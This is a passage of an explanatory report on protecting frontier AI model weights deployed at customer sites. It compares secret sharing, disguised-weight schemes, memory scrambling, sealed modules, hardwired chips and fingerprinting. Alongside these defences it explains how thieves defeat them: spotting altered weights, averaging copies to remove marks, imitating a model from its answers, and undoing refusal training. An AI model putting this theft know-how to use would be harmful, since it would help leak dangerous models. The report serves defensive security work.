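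RAND says that developers could build such a data centre today with proven technology, although it had judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. The design reaches that level partly through limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND admits rule it out for many uses. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. A company that changes its serving software every week could hardly work this way. Expertise is another constraint. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides about protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state, note that refining a general plan accurately requires subject-matter experts. A developer probably couldn't find enough of them for a hundred buildings, though it might for three.

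Customers have reasons for wanting the model nearby, and some are better than others. Low delay is a weak one for most office work. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so for a customer 2,000 kilometres away the round trip adds

4,000 kilometres ÷ 200,000 kilometres per second = 0.02 seconds

A service that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a network delay of that length makes the whole answer arrive about one token late. Real networks are somewhat slower, but a person reading text will not notice. A machine that must react within a few milliseconds can't wait that long, though it probably runs a small model anyway.

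Control over data is a more serious reason. Gekker and colleagues observe that organisations in regulated industries often require assurance that the AI provider's staff can't see their data. Confidential computing can give this assurance without moving the weights, because the customer can check the attestation before sending anything. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how one protected area can hold both the customer's questions and the decrypted weights, so the protection that keeps the questions secret also guards the weights against theft. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on such systems, as are Amazon and Anthropic. These systems won't satisfy a customer that must by law keep its data in a country where the developer has no data centre.

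Offline use is the one reason to distribute weights that centralisation can't address. A ship at sea or a classified network needs a copy it can reach without an outside connection. Even then, a government doesn't need one copy per agency. Venado serves three laboratories from one site, and a RAND-style data centre on a government's internal network could serve many more.

Some offline customers need the model only occasionally, so the developer can instead limit how long the weights are exposed. A disaster agency could store the encrypted file all year and receive the key only in an emergency. If it used the model for two weeks a year, the weights would be in plaintext about 4 per cent of the time. This helps against an intruder who gets in at a random moment, but an owner who means to steal the weights would wait for the key. Expiring keys and remote shutdown can end the exposure, as long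 as nobody has already extracted the weights.

### Splitting the file between sites

If a developer wants several sites but doesn't want a complete copy at each, it can use secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Take a single weight with the value 42, and count in hundreds, so that only the last two digits matter. The developer picks two random numbers, 17 and 68, and chooses the third so that the sum ends in 42:

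17 + 68 + 57 = 142

Each of three sites stores one of these numbers. A thief who steals 17 and 68 learns nothing about the weight, because the third number could be anything from 0 to 99, and those values would produce every possible weight equally often. The developer splits every weight in the file this way.

Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of a break in a year and that the sites are independent. With a complete copy at each, the chance of losing the model is about 3 per cent. With shares, the thief needs all three:

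0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

This takes more storage, since every share is as large as the original file, and it is fragile, since a fire at any site would destroy the only copy. Other versions of secret sharing let any two of three shares restore the file. The chance that a thief gets the model is then about one in 3,400 a year, still roughly a hundredth of the chance with three complete copies.

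But the thief doesn't have to break into all the sites in the same year. Over ten years, each site has a 9.6 per cent chance of a break, and the chance that all three have leaked is about one in 1,100. The developer can prevent this slow collection by changing the shares. If it adds 5, 20 and −25 to the three numbers, they become 22, 88 and 32, which still add up to 142. A thief who combines last year's 17 with this year's 88 and 32 gets 137, which is the wrong weight. If the shares change every year and the sites delete the old ones, the ten-year risk is about one in 100,000.

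All of this assumes that breaks at the three sites are independent. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single flaw opens all three at once, the model is a thousand times as likely to be lost that way as through three separate breaks. The sites should therefore use different administrators and equipment, which is the opposite of the advice for sites with complete copies.

A developer can get most of the benefit of splitting terabytes of weights by encrypting the file normally and splitting only the 32-byte key, for example among three executives in different cities. Someone who steals the encrypted file can't use it without the key.

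But the shares must be combined before a model can run in the normal way. Once a server has combined them, it holds the full weights in plaintext, and one break is again enough to steal them. Secret sharing therefore suits backups, files in transit and models waiting for release.

It is possible in principle to compute with the shares still separate. Multiplication is easy. To multiply the weight 42 by 2, each site doubles its own number, and the results add up correctly:

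34 + 136 + 114 = 284, which ends in 84

The steps between the multiplications are harder. After each layer, many models replace negative numbers with zero, or do something similar. Whether the total is negative can't be computed from one share, so the sites have to exchange messages. If a model had 100 layers and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, one exchange per layer would add a second to every token, and practical methods need several per layer. Putting the three machines in one room would shorten the delay, but then one intruder might reach all of them.

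The sites also have to hide the numbers that pass between layers, because anyone who sees them can calculate the weights. If an input of 2 gives an output of 6, the weight is 3. Calculating a row of 10,000 weights takes about 10,000 input-output pairs, which a busy service produces quickly.

### Keeping an essential part back

A developer can run a model on a single machine without putting the complete model within an attacker's reach, by leaving disguised weights unprotected and keeping what is needed to use them in trusted hardware. *ShadowNet* (2020) and its successors take this approach for phones and laptops. The trusted hardware would then be more like the expensive dongles that performed part of a program's calculation.

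Amulet, the scheme by Mao and colleagues, does this with few exchanges with the trusted hardware. A made-up model with two layers of one weight each, 3 and 5, illustrates the principle. An input of 2 should give 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

1. The trusted hardware picks three secret numbers: 4, 10 and 2.
2. It disguises the first weight as 3 × 10 ÷ 4 = 7.5 and the second as 5 × 2 ÷ 10 = 1. The GPU, which the customer controls, receives only these.
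3. When a request arrives, the trusted hardware disguises the input as 2 × 4 = 8.
4. The GPU calculates 8 × 7.5 × 1 = 60.
5. The trusted hardware divides by the last secret number and gets 60 ÷ 2 = 30.

The disguise on each layer cancels part of the disguise on the next, so the GPU can run the whole model without help. Amulet uses random matrices instead of single numbers, adds a fresh mask to every input, and has a separate method for the steps between multiplications. Somebody who copies the GPU's memory gets only the disguised weights.

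Amulet's slowdown of 2.8 to 4.8 times was measured on a laptop, where running the whole model in the trusted hardware took 8 to 9 times as long as Amulet did. For models of the GPT-2 family, the slowdown was about 2.9 times. A data centre with the same slowdown would need nearly three times as many chips to serve the same customers. The largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters, so the hypothetical trillion-parameter model is more than 600 times as large. Disguising a model also increased its storage, to about three times the original size for three of the five image models in one comparison.

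*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a newer scheme for image-recognition networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture. The scheme subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The trusted hardware keeps a record of these changes and uses it to correct the results after each layer. On average, the protected networks processed images at 71 per cent of the speed of the paper's baseline, against 56 per cent for the earlier scheme GroupCover. The abstract still contains a note to replace the headline figure with the real one, so the paper is clearly unfinished and its numbers need independent confirmation. The paper leaves extending the scheme to attention, a central component of language models, for future work.

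It also compares several schemes under attack. The attacker knows the design, sees everything outside the trusted hardware and has a tenth of the training data. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy relative to that of a model trained on the answers alone, without any weights.

| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy (answers alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
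| Soter | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| MirageNet's scheme | 0.56 |

Three of the older schemes barely helped. Magnitude disguises only the largest weights. A similar scheme, NNSplitter, changes just 0.002 per cent of the weights and relies on the thief not finding them. According to Zheng and colleagues, GroupCover showed how to find them. Trained weights, sorted by size, form a smooth curve, and the altered ones stand out as clumps, so the thief has to retrain only those. Soter multiplies weights by secret factors, which leaves their proportions intact, so a thief can compare them with those of a published model.

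MirageNet's score of 0.56 means that this attacker would have done better by ignoring the disguised weights and learning from the model's answers. A sensible attacker would do that, so in practice a score below 1 is no better than a score of 1. Mao and colleagues say that they don't try to prevent copying through answers.

Both schemes assume that nobody can read the trusted hardware. An attacker who does read it gets the secret numbers, removes the disguise and has the complete model. The disguise protects the weights only from someone who controls just the rest of the machine. This is useful where the trusted area is too small for the model, as on most phones. It adds much less where the hardware can protect the whole model, because one break of the trusted part still yields everything.

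The developer could avoid this dependence by keeping the missing part on its own server. The customer's machine would run most of the layers, send intermediate results to the developer and get back the output of the missing layers. A thief at the customer's site could then take only an incomplete model, and the developer could enforce revocation by refusing to compute the rest.

The thief can still record what goes to the developer and what comes back, and use it to train a replacement for the missing part. If that part is small, training the replacement may be easy, as it was with NNSplitter. If it is large, the developer has to do much of the computation itself. The customer also needs a permanent connection to the developer, and the intermediate results may reveal a lot about the prompt. A customer who can accept these drawbacks could probably use the API instead.

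### Stronger containers

Other designs leave the complete model at the site but make it harder to extract. CloakLM, research software that scrambles weights in memory, loads the layers in random order and scatters them across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. During loading, it fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone intercepting the data.

Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory. They could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed even at 64 megabytes in the same time with it. They also simulated a device that eavesdrops on the connection. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy of a small yes-or-no classifier from about 90 per cent to 50, no better than guessing.

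The overhead is low. They measured no slowdown once the model was running. Loading took an extra 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. They describe this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but the totals look more like 1.1 seconds per billion parameters, and a billion parameters take up two gigabytes at 16 bits. Depending on which rate is right, a trillion parameters would take an extra 20 to 40 minutes to load, or much less if many chips load at the same time. Either delay would be acceptable for a server that then runs for weeks.

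CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It assumes that the host computer, which stores the location of every page, is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against a customer who owns the machine or an administrator who takes it over. The test also somewhat favoured the defender, because the attackers only tried different orders of the pieces. Each 2-megabyte page still contains about a million unaltered weights, so a cleverer thief might use statistical patterns to recognise which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find a way round CloakLM.

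*Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices that shortens the time each weight spends in plaintext. The researchers showed the need for it by reading out all the weights of three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, without exploiting any flaw. In the design, weights stay encrypted in main memory, and the chip decrypts each piece in its own internal memory just before use. It decrypts in 64-byte blocks because schemes that use 4-kilobyte pages may have to fetch up to 32 times as much data. The same method might add far too much overhead on a data-centre GPU, which reads weights much faster.

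Gekker and colleagues propose the most ambitious container, a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and perform all the computation inside, with only a narrow interface for questions and answers. It would have no operating system and no instruction that could copy weights out. A trusted execution environment, by comparison, depends on dozens of components, including drivers and general-purpose software, and a flaw in any one may expose the weights. The module would hold the weights in write-once memory, which fixed circuits would connect to the area for inputs and outputs. It would also detect drilling into its case and erase its contents.

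Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules, but those contain relatively simple chips, while this one would need the equivalent of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against states, and think the complete module is several years from production. They suggest a target slowdown of less than 10 per cent, which nobody has yet demonstrated for a device of this kind. Their experts ranked the module eighth in importance among the possible measures, and confidential computing, which companies can already buy, fourth.

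For a customer's building this would be the right sort of protection, since it doesn't depend on the owner's honesty and works offline. A large model would also need many modules, each with only part of the weights. Suppose that a thief has to open 25 of them and gets past the tamper detection 90 per cent of the time:

0.9^25 ≈ 7 per cent

He would have a 7 per cent chance of getting the complete model without losing a piece. But a thief who had practised on spare modules until he almost never failed would open all 25 modules, and his method would work on every other module of that type. A module also can't stop a thief from training an imitation of the model on its answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest returning less detail with each answer or adding noise, either of which may make the model less useful to honest customers.

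A more radical design has no weight file at all. The Canadian company Taalas makes chips whose wiring is tailored to one model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the company's first product, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, though added weights allow small adjustments. Willison (2026) reports its speed in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. The company stores the weights in 3 and 6 bits, which reduces quality somewhat. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* relays the company's claim that it has also run DeepSeek's much larger R1 on 30 chips.

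Chips with a model's weights built into their wiring exist, but they were designed for speed and low cost. The model used was Llama 3.1, which is free to download, so there was no secret to protect. Using such chips to protect secret weights seems to be only an idea so far. It would make stolen weights harder to copy. A thief who stole one set of chips would have one working model, and to make a second he would have to recover the weights from the wiring. Specialists can do this with some simpler chips by stripping them layer by layer under a microscope. Doing it for billions of weights would be slow and expensive, but a state that managed it once would have an ordinary file that it could easily copy.

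The design also makes the chip factory a target for theft, because it receives plans that contain every weight. The chips can't be changed, so the developer can't fix a fault in the model or replace it after a leak without making new hardware. A stolen set of chips will run for as long as the chips last.

### Marked copies

A developer can give each customer a slightly different copy of the weights, so that the developer can trace a leaked file to its source. The developer picks weights at secret positions and moves each one up or down by an amount too small to affect the model's answers, using a different pattern for each customer. Seven weights are enough to tell 100 customers apart, because they allow 2^7 = 128 patterns. To identify the source of a leak, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and looks up the pattern.

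Compressing or retraining a stolen copy blurs the pattern, so the developer can repeat each mark on many weights. If the random change to a typical weight is ten times as large as the nudge, the mark can't be detected in a single weight. But averaging over 10,000 weights shrinks the random changes by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000), so the nudge is then ten times as large as they are. To trace thieves who sell access to the model without publishing the file, the developer can also train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase.

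Fingerprints deter leaks through fear of discovery. To use invented figures, suppose a contract sets a $200 million penalty for a leak, and a security measure would cut a site's yearly risk of one from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Without fingerprints (1 per cent chance of tracing the leak): 0.5% × 1% × $200 million = $10,000 a year

With fingerprints (80 per cent): 0.5% × 80% × $200 million = $800,000 a year

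The operator now has a reason to spend up to $800,000 a year on the measure, where before it had almost none. The same applies to an employee who wants to share the model with friends, if the mark identifies his copy and few people had access to it. However, a fingerprint usually identifies a site, and the site may have been burgled.

Tracing a leaked model does not recover it. Miqu carried a watermark, but the file was already public when Mistral confirmed its origin. Tracing is also a weak deterrent against a state that keeps its copy secret, because the developer never gets a file to examine.

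A thief with two copies can find some of the marks by comparing them. Take four marked positions, with + for a nudge up and − for a nudge down:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | + | + | − | − |
| Customer B | + | − | + | − |
| Average of both | + | 0 | 0 | − |

The copies differ at positions 2 and 3, so the thief knows that these carry marks, and averaging cancels them. Positions 1 and 4 are the same in both copies, so he can't tell that they are marked. The surviving marks match A and B, but they may also match an innocent customer whose copy has the same marks at those positions. If the patterns are random, two copies agree at half of the marked positions, five copies at 6 per cent and ten at 0.2 per cent.

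Mathematicians have designed codes that still identify at least one member of such a group with high probability. The number of marks they need grows roughly with the square of the group's size, but a file with a trillion weights has room for them. It is less clear how well the marks survive averaging followed by compression and retraining. Even so, a thief who wants to stay anonymous has to rob at least two sites, or find a partner at another one, which is harder than taking a single copy.

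### Less to lose

A developer can also put a less valuable model on customers' hardware and keep its best one on its own servers. The Mistral model that leaked as Miqu, for instance, was already old.

The commercial motive to steal a model weakens as the model ages. In the earlier example of an attacker who pays $10 million for an attempt, theft stopped being profitable 72 days after a model's release if open models were four months behind. A developer that waited those ten weeks before shipping a model to customers would lose few customers to such thieves. If open models are eight months behind, the wait is 28 weeks.

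Customers give up those weeks or months of progress, which matters a lot in some fields. For example, a government that wants to find flaws in its own networks needs a model at least as good as its opponents'. Once the developer's model is no better than an open one, customers can download the open one for free. The offer therefore makes commercial sense only while the model is still ahead, which is also when it is worth stealing. Google and Cirrascale already sell the full Gemini to run on customers' premises, so competition seems to push developers towards shipping newer models.

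A smaller model costs the customer less to run and can do less. A model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each would fit on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. Anyone who downloaded it after a leak could also run it on one accelerator, so a small model loses the protection of needing a rack of expensive chips. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the model can do.

If the main worry is misuse, a model's dangerous abilities matter more than its age or size. A developer could leave detailed material about pathogens out of the training data for its on-premises model, or wait to deploy the model until open models can do the same things, so that a leak would add little danger. Training the model to refuse is not enough, since a thief can undo that training, with relatively few examples according to Gekker and colleagues. Removing knowledge also makes the model less useful to vaccine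 researchers, who need some of the same facts that help someone make a pathogen.

Customers can combine a model on their own hardware with one hosted by the developer. A hospital could run an older model on its own server for patient records and send questions without personal data to the newest model in the developer's data centre. The hospital would go without the newest model only for work on patient records, and the developer wouldn't have to put that model on the hospital's server.

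### Effects, costs and remaining failure points

| Design | What it reduces | Cost | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Number of sites | No offline use for some customers | Staff and shared flaws at the remaining sites |
| Secure inference data centre (proposal) | Number of sites and chance of a break | Fixed software, limited connectivity | Insiders, hidden data in answers, errors in a proof's assumptions |
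| Key released only when needed | Time of exposure | The model isn't ready at once | An owner who waits for the key |
| Secret sharing | Share of the weights at each site | Extra storage; far too slow for running a large model | The server that combines the shares, or a flaw common to all sites |
| Disguised weights (research prototypes) | Usefulness of what lies outside trusted hardware | Answers take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long with Amulet; MirageNet runs at 71% of its baseline speed | One break of the trusted hardware |
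| Part of the model with the developer | Share of the weights at the site | Permanent connection, some loss of privacy | A thief who trains a replacement |
| CloakLM (research software) | Chance that raw memory yields a model | About a second of loading time per gigabyte | Anyone who controls the host |
| Secure weight module (proposal) | Chance of a break | Years of development | A new physical attack, or imitation from answers |
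| Weights in silicon (chips exist, but not as protection) | Ease of copying | No updates, some loss of quality | Plans at the factory, recovery from the chip, theft of the chips |
| Fingerprints | Temptation to leak | A separate copy for each customer | Secret theft, or several copies combined |
| Older or less capable models | Value of what a thief gets | Months of progress, or missing abilities | Misuse of whatever the model can still do |
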